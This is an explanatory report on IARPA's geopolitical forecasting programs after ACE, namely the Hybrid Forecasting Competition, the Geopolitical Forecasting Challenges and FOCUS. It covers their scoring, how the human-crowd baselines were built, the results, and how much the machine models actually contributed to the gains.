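# IARPA's forecasting programs after ACE: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenges and FOCUS

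## What did IARPA want to learn after ACE, and how did it set up the test?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. It mostly pays universities and companies to work on the same problem for three to five years while an independent team evaluates their results. One such problem has been geopolitical forecasting, which means estimating the probability that, for example, a government will fall, a disease will spread or an oil price will pass some level by a fixed date. Between 2017 and 2020 IARPA ran three efforts in this field. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) paid research teams to combine human forecasts with statistical models. Two Geopolitical Forecasting (GF) Challenges offered prize money to members of the public who could beat a human crowd's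 forecasts. The FOCUS program tested forecasts of what would have happened if some past circumstance had been different.

In IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which ran from 2011 to 2015, rival teams gathered probabilities from thousands of volunteers and looked for the best way to combine them into one forecast per question. IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, as Horowitz reported in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled that IARPA thought it ambitious to beat the plain average of the crowd by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and beat the benchmark methods by more than 50%, according to the slides that HFC's program manager, Seth Goldstein,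 showed to prospective bidders (Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers' Day*). ACE therefore established that a well-managed crowd forecasts far better than a simple average of its members. But people made all the forecasts, and computers weighted and combined them, so ACE did not show what a statistical model of the events themselves could have added.

Machine forecasting had developed separately. Goldstein described a CIA system that forecast political instability by country two years ahead, with about 80% accuracy, and a Defense Department system that issued monthly forecasts of insurgency and ethnic violence. IARPA's Open Source Indicators program used more than 30,000 data feeds to forecast civil unrest in individual cities each day. It predicted 85% of the events, and 70% of its alarms were correct. These figures can't be compared with ACE's results because the systems forecast different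 events and measured accuracy differently.

The case for combining the two traditions rested more on argument than on evidence. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), a paper by members of one HFC team, argues that models do well where a long, clean record exists and badly on rare events or when conditions change, while people can reason from scattered information but tire when there are many questions, so each should make up for the other's weaknesses. Goldstein could point to a few successes, among them a 40% cut in error when researchers averaged polls, economic models and expert opinion on US presidential elections, and some chess matches in which people with computers beat computers alone. But Goldstein also conceded that most such research was retrospective or unrelated to forecasting, and that little of it explained which kind of cooperation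 works best, a gap HFC had to fill.

### Scoring a forecast

As a common measure of accuracy, IARPA used the Brier score, which takes the gap between the probability on each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), squares each gap and adds the squares. Scores range from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 2 for certainty in the wrong one. If a yes/no question resolves yes, a forecaster who said 90% yes and 10% no scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02, while one who said 80% yes scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. The bolder forecaster does four times as well, a comparison that HeroX, the website that hosted the GF Challenges, also gave to entrants in *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge*. If the question resolves no, the bolder forecaster does worse, scoring 1.62 against 1.28. A forecaster who knows nothing and splits the probability evenly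 gets 0.5 on a yes/no question and 0.8 on one with five options.

Questions stayed open for weeks or months, and a forecast that becomes correct only on the last day is of little use to a policymaker. IARPA therefore calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open and averaged these into a mean daily Brier score. A forecaster who gave the correct answer an 80% probability for the first half of the period and 90% for the second would score 0.05. For questions with ordered answers, such as price ranges for oil, a variant of the score gave partial credit for probability placed near the correct range.

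Goldstein put the Brier score of ACE's best methods at about 0.15, roughly what a forecaster would get by always giving 72% to the correct answer on yes/no questions. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so a later program could not use that score as its benchmark. A fair test needed a human crowd answering the same questions at the same time.

### The crowd to beat

IARPA built that crowd forecast with a recipe from ACE. HeroX's rules describe it in outline:

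1. Keep only recent forecasts. The calculation takes each person's latest forecast and drops the people who have gone longest without giving one, since their numbers may predate important news.
2. Weight the people who remain. Those with a better record on past questions count for more, as do those who update often and those who have completed a short training course.
3. Average the weighted forecasts, then push the result towards 0 or 1.

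The last move, extremizing, looks odd at first. Its justification is that different people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten forecasters each have their own reason to say 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would usually be more confident than that, yet the average stays at 70%. A standard correction replaces the average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a constant greater than 1. With a = 1.5, an average of 70% becomes about 78% and an average of 30% becomes about 22%, while 50% stays put. Under the Brier score this particular adjustment pays only if events that the crowd puts at 70% in fact happen more than about 74% of the time. If the crowd's 70% already means 70%, extremizing makes the forecast worse. The right value of a therefore depends on the crowd, and one taken from ACE need not suit another group of people.

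Such a baseline can be hard to beat. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) rebuilt an aggregate of this kind from ACE data covering 303 yes/no questions and nearly 700,000 forecasts. It kept the latest 72% of forecasts on each question and used a = 1.5. Each forecaster's weight was the product of two scores between 0.1 and 1, one for accuracy and one for frequency of updating, so the best forecaster could count a hundred times as much as the worst. Martin took these settings from earlier work without tuning them, yet the aggregate was better than any of the statistical models Martin trained on the same data at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Entrants in HFC and the GF Challenges therefore faced a much stronger baseline than the plain average that ACE's teams had to beat.

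### What counted as a hybrid

Goldstein's 2016 slides defined a hybrid method broadly, as any interaction between human forecasters and a machine model fed by collected data. Software that merely combined human forecasts, as in ACE, did not qualify. The slides distinguish three types:

- A *between-question* hybrid assigns whole questions to people or to machines. For leadership changes, say, it might average expert opinion for partly democratic countries and use historical frequencies for autocracies.
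- A *within-question* hybrid merges human and machine forecasts of the same question into a single number.
- A *composite* hybrid mixes the two approaches. Analysts might see a model's output before they forecast some questions, while on others trading programs bid against people in a prediction market.

IARPA refused entries that relied only on people or only on machines. It excluded machine-only entries on the grounds that an analyst will always take part in intelligence work, so a method without people would be no use to the agencies. This meant that no team could win by showing that people were unnecessary. IARPA also excluded "simple ensemble methods", though the distinction was slight, since Goldstein's own example of a within-question hybrid was a weighted average of economists' forecasts and those of a time-series model.

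Goldstein planned to ask 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as ACE, on subjects from inflation and elections to troop movements and epidemics. Teams would probably have to answer at least 70% of them. No crowd of ordinary size could give all those questions steady attention, so teams had to decide where human effort would make a difference and leave the rest to models. Goldstein called this "analytic triage". A hybrid could therefore improve on the crowd either by being more accurate or by covering more questions with the same people.

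HFC also assigned forecasters differently from ACE. An ACE team could gain an edge by finding and keeping exceptional forecasters, which accounted for much of the Good Judgment Project's success. For HFC, IARPA planned a randomized controlled trial in which the organizers would recruit one pool of forecasters and randomly assign them to the research teams or to a control group, whose forecasts would be processed with the ACE method. This way, a team could not beat the control group by recruiting better forecasters.

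The trials came close to this plan. According to Beger (2019), the first ran from March to November 2018 with 188 questions, and incoming forecasters saw either a bare question page, a page with charts of past data, or a page with charts and a machine forecast. The second ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions. Its forecasters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, and earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues report that the rules also forbade hand-tuning, so software had to choose the data and the model for each question by itself, sometimes with only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source. This made the test realistic for a system meant to run at scale, but it weakened the machine forecasts, because a specialist with a week to work could have built a better model for many of the questions.

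In the 2019 trial, the control group drew on the same pool of workers as the teams but used a different website, which the testers ran and which showed no historical charts. This weakens the comparison, because a gap between a team and the control group could come from the site or the charts as well as from the machine forecasts. Each team could also submit up to 40 official versions of its method, which gave it many chances at a good score.

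### Teams and timeline

IARPA held the Proposers' Day in February 2016, issued its call for proposals that September and launched HFC on August 18, 2017. The announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, names three winning teams. Raytheon BBN Technologies, a defense research company, led one under a contract worth $14.5 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA hybrid forecasting*. The University of Southern California led another, with partners that included Stanford and Fordham, and built the system called SAGE. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, led the third. MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, tested the systems with Cultivate Labs, which makes forecasting software, and Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the ACE winner.

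HRL Laboratories also received an IARPA award for the competition, but IARPA's own summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists only Raytheon BBN and USC as lead performers and gives no reason for HRL's absence. HRL's system, MATRICS, was meant to treat people and algorithms as peers in one crowd and use the habits of the most accurate members to improve the rest, according to the company's *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017). The team presented the system at a conference in 2019, in Huber, Johnson and colleagues' *MATRICS*.

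The program also ended early. Goldstein had planned for 48 months, with about 15 for pilot work and 33 for the randomized trial, and a new round of testing in each of the last three years. According to IARPA's summary, the program lasted nearly three years and ended in May 2020. Teams got two rounds instead of three, so the systems behind the published results did not get the planned final year of refinement.

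The GF Challenges ran alongside the two trials. IARPA announced the first in January 2018 and ran it from March 7 to September 7 of that year, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants received a live feed of the human crowd's forecasts and answered largely the same questions as the HFC teams. They did not have to build a hybrid, so they could try approaches that HFC had ruled out. IARPA told entrants that if a very good human forecaster could match the hybrids "then we have learned something", though it thought this extremely unlikely. The second challenge opened in May 2019 with $250,000 in prizes, according to HeroX's *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2*. Axios's *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) quotes Goldstein as hoping to find "the next Swiss patent clerk doing forecasting in his spare time". The winners were named in early March 2020.

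According to IARPA's official biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019), Goldstein was also managing FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) by September 2019. The program aimed to improve how agencies draw lessons from past events, which always involves guessing how things would have gone otherwise.

### Adoption since 2020

IARPA appears to have funded no public successor to these programs since 2020, and the agencies they were meant to serve have been slow to adopt even ACE's methods. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), a white paper for Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that the agencies still delivered analysis much as they had for decades. Earlier attempts to make crowd forecasting routine had failed for bureaucratic reasons, and the National Intelligence Council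 was about to try again with a pilot platform. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed people about those attempts, who described three obstacles: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers with little interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. A better hybrid system would not have removed any of these by itself. The methods have some users outside the agencies, and Martin mentions the British government's Cosmic Bazaar and a forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND that advises the US government. But in May 2026, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* was still arguing that US analysts should fit forecasting into the structured techniques they already use.

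## Did anyone beat the human crowd?

At least three entrants did, though the margins are hard to compare. SAGE's error in the second HFC trial was about 10% lower than the control group's. In the first Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, one team won a bonus that required beating the crowd baseline, but IARPA later judged that no method had significantly beaten it. The winner of the second challenge beat its baseline by at least 20%.

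### SAGE against the control group

The second HFC trial, in 2019, produced the only published comparison of a hybrid system with the control group. SAGE had 547 forecasters and the control group had 538. About half of the 398 questions had yes/no answers, and the rest had three to five possible answers. The average question stayed open for 87 days. The control group made slightly more forecasts per person (148) than SAGE (134).

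In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, the SAGE team reported a mean daily Brier score of 0.3065 for its best official method and 0.3398 for the best control method. SAGE's score was 9.8% lower. On yes/no questions, that is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 61% probability and always giving it 59%.

Both sides chose their best method after the results were in. Each could run 40 official versions and 60 experimental ones, which were meant for riskier ideas. The best experimental versions scored 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control group, a gap of 8%, so the lead does not depend much on whether one compares official or experimental versions. More important, SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. It drew on 1,085 people, twice as many as the method it beat, and this matters a great deal in explaining the lead.

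The SAGE team also expressed the gap as a Cohen's d of 0.126. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A d of 0.126 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 here, so the scores varied far more from question to question than between the two systems. By the usual convention, even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked SAGE score would beat a randomly picked control score about 54% of the time. An analyst would not notice this advantage over a handful of questions, only over hundreds.

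The gap may be real even though d is small, because differences in question difficulty inflate the spread of scores, which lowers d. Both systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would remove those differences. However, the paper does not report how many questions SAGE did better on, or give a confidence interval for the gap.

In its summary of the program, IARPA claims a 10% increase in accuracy over the baseline. It doesn't name the system or the trial, but the figure matches SAGE's. The other two teams seem to have published descriptions of their systems but no scores against the control group. Raytheon (2018), for example, described search tools and automatic alerts to save forecasters time, displays of the machine's reasoning, and software that gave more weight to people with good records. Without those scores, nobody outside the program can tell whether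 SAGE was the best of the HFC systems or whether a second, independently built system also beat the crowd.

### What survives from the 2018 trial

No comparison of the hybrid systems with the control group seems to have appeared for the first trial either. That trial relied at first on volunteers, most of whom made few or no forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, counted 1,939 volunteers who joined SAGE and spent an average of 51 minutes on psychological tests. Only 559 of them made a forecast, and 326 made five or more. In May 2018 the organizers brought in Mechanical Turk workers to get enough forecasters.

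*Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) compared the volunteers and the paid workers with forecasting software that Beger and Ward had built for their team. Over 156 questions between May and August 2018, the volunteers' forecasts scored 0.32 on average and the paid workers' 0.43, where lower is better. The software scored 0.39 but could forecast only 49 of the questions. On those, the workers did about as well as the software, and the volunteers did better than either. These scores are for individual forecasts before aggregation, so they cannot show whether a complete hybrid system beat a complete crowd. However, the volunteers were considerably better forecasters than the paid workers who replaced them, which matters when judging how strong a baseline the 2019 contestants faced.

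### The first GF Challenge

The first public challenge, which ran alongside the 2018 trial, ranked entrants by net Brier points. For each day a question was open, the organizers subtracted the entrant's Brier score from the crowd baseline's. They added up these differences over all days and questions, so an entrant who copied the crowd scored zero.

Suppose the crowd gave an event a 70% chance and an entrant said 80%. If the event happened, the entrant gained 0.10 points for each day of disagreement (0.18 − 0.08). If it did not, the entrant lost 0.30 a day (1.28 − 0.98). The higher forecast therefore gained points on average only if the event was more than 75% likely. Because points accumulated daily, a question open for six months could count many times as much as one that closed in two weeks.

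Days before an entrant's first forecast on a question counted as zero, so there was no penalty for not forecasting. To prevent entrants from choosing only questions that suited them, HeroX's rules reserved the top five prizes for those who forecast at least 70% of the questions and beat the crowd on more than half of the ones they tried. The second condition could exclude an entrant from these prizes despite a high total score, if that total came from a few large wins and the entrant lost narrowly to the crowd on most questions.

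On August 31, a week before the end, IARPA relaxed the standard. If fewer than five entrants met the original one, it would award "Second Chance" prizes, worth half as much, to those who had beaten the crowd on at least a third of their questions. The organizers said they had reviewed the leaderboard, success rates and how entrants compared with the HFC teams, and acknowledged that they had "set an extremely high bar". Evidently few entrants were on course to beat the crowd on most questions.

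A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), entered as DigitalDelphi, won first place and the prize for election questions. According to APL, the challenge had 165 questions, sometimes with 80 open at once, and the team finished ahead of 16 others. HeroX's page lists 820 teams, so most teams that signed up probably never competed seriously.

A team called BEEFERS took second place and won the Star Forecaster bonus. The bonus is the more informative result because it required beating both the crowd baseline and the best HFC method. IARPA had set aside $30,000 for entrants in second to fifth place who did this, and $40,000 for a first-place "Ultimate Forecaster". It compared mean daily Brier scores for these bonuses, so that long questions counted no more than short ones. If IARPA applied its rules as written, an outside team with no research contract forecast better in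 2018 than every hybrid system IARPA was funding.

IARPA listed "no winner" for the Ultimate Forecaster bonus and gave no reason. DigitalDelphi may have led on net points without a low enough mean daily score, since the two measures weight questions differently. Or the reason may be that the rules barred the Defense Department's university-affiliated research centers, including Johns Hopkins APL, from receiving prize money.

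When IARPA launched the next contest, it reported in IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* that the best methods in this one were comparable with the crowd baseline and none was significantly better. BEEFERS's lead over the baseline must therefore have been slim. Most entrants used only the human forecasts that IARPA supplied. They reworked the method from ACE, and a few used neural networks to set the weights. Only two entrants brought in outside data or models, "with mixed success".

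EPFL's *PhD students win the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge* (2018) reports that a team from the Swiss university tried two approaches. One analyzed text. The other, which adjusted the weights on the crowd's forecasts as the contest went on, won the prize for European economic questions.

The first challenge was therefore largely a contest in aggregating forecasts and tested hybrid forecasting very little. IARPA concluded that this line of work had been "mined to exhaustion" and that the same techniques alone were extremely unlikely to produce significant further gains.

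### The second GF Challenge

For the second challenge, in 2019, IARPA raised the prize money, nearly doubled the number of questions and changed the scoring. It now measured each entrant's percentage improvement over the crowd baseline. Until an entrant made a first forecast on a question, the organizers filled in equal probabilities for every answer, which gave a daily Brier score of 0.5 on a yes/no question. Entrants could run up to 40 methods, and IARPA said it hoped they would use data beyond the human forecasts. The bonus rules no longer required entrants to beat the HFC teams.

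IARPA scored 304 questions and published the winners' names and payments, though apparently not their scores. Readers can still estimate the winners' margins over the baseline from the payments. The top five received fixed prizes plus shares of a bonus pool. Beating the baseline by 5% put an entrant in tier 1, 10% in tier 2, 15% in tier 3 and 20% in tier 4. The pool was $30,000 multiplied by the winner's tier number, and each of the top five received a number of shares equal to their own tier number.

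Subtracting the fixed prizes from the payments that IARPA announced leaves bonuses that add up to $120,000, the pool for a tier 4 winner. They divide into 13 equal shares of $9,230.77:

| Place | Entrant | Total paid | Fixed prize | Bonus | Shares | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cassandre | $69,923.08 | $33,000 | $36,923.08 | 4 | at least 20% |
| 2 | datscilly | $49,692.31 | $22,000 | $27,692.31 | 3 | 15% to 20% |
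| 3 | michalbod | $42,692.31 | $15,000 | $27,692.31 | 3 | 15% to 20% |
| 4 | Ckar | $28,461.54 | $10,000 | $18,461.54 | 2 | 10% to 15% |
| 5 | EagleWings | $16,730.77 | $7,500 | $9,230.77 | 1 | 5% to 10% |

In 2019, a year after IARPA had found no method significantly better than the crowd, five entrants beat the crowd by 5% or more. It is unclear how they did it. Winners had to send IARPA a description of their method, up to about four pages long, to collect their prize money, but none of these descriptions seems to be public. Entrants did not have to build a hybrid, so a skilled person could have made the forecasts by hand and written just enough code to submit them. The results therefore don't show whether machines contributed to the improvement.

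The baseline itself may have become easier to beat. IARPA described the crowd behind it as "hundreds of non-expert forecasters", and by 2019 HFC was recruiting from Mechanical Turk, whose workers had done much worse than volunteers the year before. If the challenge's crowd also came from Mechanical Turk, the ACE methods had weaker forecasts to combine, and an entrant of the same ability could have shown a larger improvement over the baseline than in 2018. The bigger prizes and the penalty for sitting out may also have led entrants to try harder.

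### Why 20% does not mean twice as good as SAGE

The challenge winner's 20% improvement and SAGE's 10% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that amateurs did twice as well as a funded research team. The two contests overlapped in time and probably shared many questions, but SAGE's score covers 398 questions and the challenge's 304, and a percentage improvement depends on how hard the questions were as well as on the forecasters' skill. SAGE also had to beat the best of the control group's many methods, chosen afterwards, while challenge entrants had to beat a single baseline set in advance. HFC's ban on hand-tuning did not apply to challenge entrants, who could use any method they could describe.

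The largest difference is in how many competitors each winner beat. HeroX's page for the second challenge lists about 1,200 teams, each allowed 40 methods, and the top score among so many attempts owes something to luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) showed that luck can matter much more than intuition suggests.

Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes/no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. The best contestant missed by almost nothing and the worst by 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, someone who missed by 10 points beat someone who missed by 15 about 78% of the time. But the winner of the full tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

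This happens because the best forecasters make nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, as if they were a single entrant. Contestants who miss by about 10 percentage points score worse on average, but their errors vary, and there are enough of them that a few will happen to err on the right side on most questions. If 100 events each have exactly a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25 on Aldous's scale, which is half the Brier score summed over the questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random should expect 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 300 contestants of mixed ability, Aldous expected a winning score of around 23, which would appear to be 8% better than a perfect forecaster's.

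Aldous mentioned the first Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge and asked whether such prizes identify the best forecasters. The answer depends on how good the field is. When Aldous modeled a field in which even the best contestants missed by 15 points, winners came more often from the top of the field, though still less reliably than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants' mistakes are independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make similar mistakes, which leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

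Luck alone probably cannot account for a 20% margin over 304 questions. In the coin-flip example, the number of points a lucky winner can gain stays roughly constant as questions are added, so the margin shrinks as a percentage, from 8% with 100 questions to about 3% with 300. A larger field would raise it, and so would related questions, such as several about the price of oil in the same month, because they behave like fewer independent ones. Even so, it would be surprising if chance had lifted one entrant to 20% and two more past 15%. Some of the winners probably did forecast better than the baseline, but their order is weak evidence of who was best, and cassandre's real advantage was probably smaller than the measured one. Picking the best of many entries should have inflated SAGE's lead less, since its 40 official versions were variations on one system and the control group's score was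 also the best of several.

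## How much of the gain came from the machine forecasts?

Probably less than half of the gain came from the machine forecasts, and possibly almost none did. When the SAGE team broke down its lead over the control group, a better way of combining human forecasts and a larger crowd accounted for nearly all of it. The machine forecasts may also have helped indirectly, by improving the judgment of people who saw them, but the trial could not separate that effect from several others.

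### How SAGE combined people and models

About 45% of the questions in the 2019 trial concerned a number with a published history, such as an exchange rate. For these, SAGE's software parsed the question, found the matching data and fitted a time-series model, mainly ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series from its own past values and past errors. Its forecast was a bell curve around a central estimate, and the share of the area under the curve within an answer's range became that answer's probability. For example, if the central estimate for an oil price was $62 with a standard deviation of $4, the probability of a price above $60 was about 69%. The remaining questions had no obvious data series. SAGE had other models for some of them, including questions on elections and leaders' resignations, but these models covered few questions or forecast poorly.

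SAGE showed some participants a model's forecast before they made their own, and it included a model's forecast with the human ones when it calculated the final probability. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* reports that the best-scoring method counted a model as eight forecasters of average skill on time-series questions and as four on the rest.

If the model forecasts 60% and every person forecasts 30%, then, ignoring SAGE's other adjustments, the combined forecast is (8 × 60 + 4 × 30) / 12 = 50% with four people and (8 × 60 + 40 × 30) / 48 = 35% with forty. The model outweighs the people when few have forecast, and its influence shrinks as more do. The team had first tried giving the model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight. If that fraction were a quarter, the result would be 36% however many people had forecast.

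In the 2019 trial, human forecasts usually far outnumbered the model's. The two crowds behind SAGE's best method together made about 384 forecasts per question, counting updates. At any time, SAGE used only the newest 40% of forecasts and gave less weight to the older ones in that group. But if at least 60 average forecasters remained, the model's share of the final probability was below 12%.

### Where the lead came from

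To explain the lead of 0.0333 Brier points, the SAGE team recalculated past forecasts, adding one part of the system at a time:

| What the calculation included | Lead over the best control method | Share of the full lead |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined by SAGE's method | 0.010 | about 31% |
| The same, plus SAGE's own forecasters | 0.032 | about 97% |
| The same, plus model forecasts at the last stage | 0.0333 | 100% |

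The first 31% did not come from machine forecasts. SAGE's method for combining human forecasts differed from the others mainly in extremizing less, especially early in the season. Methods developed on ACE's volunteers may have pushed the paid workers' average too far toward 0% or 100%.

Adding SAGE's own forecasters supplied another 66% of the gain, but it changed several things at once. It doubled the crowd and brought in people who had used SAGE's website, with its charts. Many of them had also seen model forecasts, and some had taken a training course. The published breakdown doesn't compare SAGE's crowd with the control group's when both are combined by the same method, which would have been a cleaner test.

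Adding the model forecasts at the end contributed only about 3% of the gain, or 0.001 points. This somewhat understates their value, because it counts only what they added to the crowd's forecasts, and part of that crowd had seen model forecasts. The model forecasts' share would probably have been larger if the team had added them directly to the control group's forecasts.

The SAGE team nevertheless called the models key to its success. Its evidence is that, on questions for which its strongest model was available, the combined forecast of people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than that of people who had not, and adding the model again at the last stage improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself.

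Even if these improvements were all real, they would not explain most of SAGE's 9.8% lead. Participants could see a model forecast on 177 of the 398 questions, or 44%. If those questions were about as hard as the others, an improvement of 8% or 9% on them averages out to about 4% over the whole set, which is roughly 40% of the lead. The real share was probably smaller, since only a third of the people whose forecasts went into the best method were in groups that saw model forecasts.

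### Did seeing a model make people better forecasters?

SAGE randomly assigned its participants to three versions of the question page. The team adjusted everyone's scores for the difficulty of each question, so that 0 is average and lower is better:

| Group | People | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (no charts or models) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
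| Charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a model forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and an adjustable model | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores, so SAGE's charts and models did not improve the typical forecast. People who saw a model did better than the control group only at the better end of the scores. The SAGE team concluded that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. On questions with charts, it reported a score of −0.618 for skilled forecasters who saw a model and −0.545 for the control group, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations.

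This evidence that skilled people benefited is weaker than it looks. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, which suggests that the percentiles describe single scores rather than each person's average. If so, the best quarter of the scores may not have come from the best forecasters. The group that saw a fixed model forecast also had the most widely spread scores, and a wider spread by itself tends to produce more very good scores as well as more very bad ones.

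The adjustable version let people choose a different model, change the range of data or enter their own estimate and have the software turn it into probabilities. SAGE included it because earlier research had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter its output. Participants rarely used these tools. Their group had the best mean score of the three on SAGE, but the tools cannot explain that, because the group did not do well on the questions with charts.

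In the first trial, in 2018, Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart improved a person's forecasts a little and seeing a model's forecast made them a little worse. Volunteers with charts alone scored 0.25, those with neither 0.30 and those with both 0.37 (lower is better). But the volunteers with charts alone were also ahead by about the same margin on questions that had no chart, so something other than the charts must have set them apart. The software also had bugs during this trial and used the wrong data for a question about Iraq's oil production.

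People did not benefit from good models either, so bad models cannot be the whole explanation. Beger and Ward picked out ten questions on which the software had beaten every group of people. Volunteers who had seen its forecasts did worse on these questions than volunteers who had not. The samples were tiny (40 people in one group and 8 in the other), but the result suggests that people were not following the model.

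Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, measured how far SAGE's unpaid volunteers moved towards a model. They assumed that a person's forecast y is a weighted average of what the person already believed, x, and the model's forecast, m:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

The researchers could not directly observe x, a person's belief before seeing the model's forecast, so they estimated it from people who had seen only the chart. The average α, the weight people gave their own belief, was 0.86, so people moved about 14% of the way to the model's forecast. Someone who believed 30% and saw a model forecast of 60% would typically have answered about 34%.

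Abeliuk and colleagues ranked forecasters by skill on 126 separate questions that had no model forecasts, which avoids the problem with the percentiles above. The more skilled half gave the model a baseline weight of about 15%, compared with about 7% for the less skilled half. The more skilled half also relied on the model more when it was more accurate than most people, while the less skilled half did not clearly do so. Both groups changed their forecasts more when the model supported the answer they already favored, and this bias was nearly twice as strong in the less skilled half.

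Abeliuk and colleagues simulated people trusting the models more and found that the gains on questions with good models were offset by losses on questions with bad ones. People needed to know when to trust the model, and SAGE gave them little information to judge that. The researchers suggested showing how well a model had done on similar questions.

SAGE also tested training as a possible remedy. It randomly assigned some of its 2019 participants to a half-hour cartoon course on probability, how the models worked and how to weigh a model's forecast against one's own knowledge. The others read popular articles about forecasting. Trained people forecast better afterwards (Cohen's d = 0.56), which means a randomly chosen trained person would beat an untrained one about 65% of the time. This is one of the largest effects in the trial, but it doesn't show that people learned to use the models,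 because the course also taught general lessons about probability, which ACE had already shown to help.

### How good were the models themselves?

The SAGE team compared its models' forecasts on 153 questions from 2019 with those of people who had not seen the models. The best model averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent values more weight. It was more accurate than the plain average of the human forecasts but slightly less accurate than the best method for combining them. More elaborate models, including a neural network, did worse because they needed more data to tune than the trial provided.

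A few terrible forecasts, often caused by faulty data, accounted for much of the models' average error. Some publishers, such as the OECD, revised past figures when they issued new ones. The team concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and spent more time checking data.

Models and people tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between the best model's scores and those of the best human aggregate was only 0.3, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together exactly. This makes combining their forecasts worthwhile. On a yes/no question, the Brier score of the average of two forecasts p and q equals the average of their separate scores minus (p − q)²/2. If a model gives 60%, people give 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20. A forecast of 70% scores 0.18. The more the two forecasts differ, the more averaging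 them improves on their mean score, but the combination consistently beats the better of the two only if they are about equally accurate.

Choosing between the human and machine forecasts for each question would have been better still, and IARPA had hoped that teams would learn which questions to leave to machines. In the 2018 data, Beger and Ward saw that the software did better on counts of hacking incidents and of killings by the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, which a person would have had to compile from lists of individual events. People did better on food prices and most financial questions, perhaps because they could use news that had appeared since the last monthly figure. But there were only two or three questions of some of these types. With the larger 2019 data set, the SAGE team tried to predict when a model would beat the human aggregate. Given one question where the model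 won and one where it lost, the team's best method ranked them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Forecasting with fewer people

The strongest argument for the machine forecasts is that they help most when few people forecast each question. The SAGE team deleted random groups of participants from its data and recalculated the combined forecasts with and without models. As more people were removed, the human-only forecasts lost much more accuracy than those that included a model. The combining rule makes this expected, since a model given the weight of eight people has more influence when only five people are left. An agency with thousands of questions and a few hundred analysts would have few forecasts per question, whereas the 2019 trial had hundreds.

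The simulation covered only questions for which SAGE had a good model. More than half the questions in the trial had no suitable data series, and on those questions, having too few people would have hurt SAGE much as it would hurt any crowd.

Software could also help a small crowd forecast better without making forecasts itself. SAGE's recommendation system steered people towards questions that suited them and cut their error by up to 7%. In a separate simulation, the team repeatedly dropped the least accurate forecasters and capped the number of people on popular questions. The plain average of the remaining 38% of forecasts scored 0.375, compared with 0.397 for all the forecasts (lower is better). That improvement of more than 5% is about as large as the one the team attributed to showing people model forecasts.

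### What language models change

SAGE's models could use numerical data but not news reports, so SAGE had little to offer on questions about elections, treaties and resignations. Language models can attempt any question that a person can, including these, and they have become far more accurate than the models IARPA tested.

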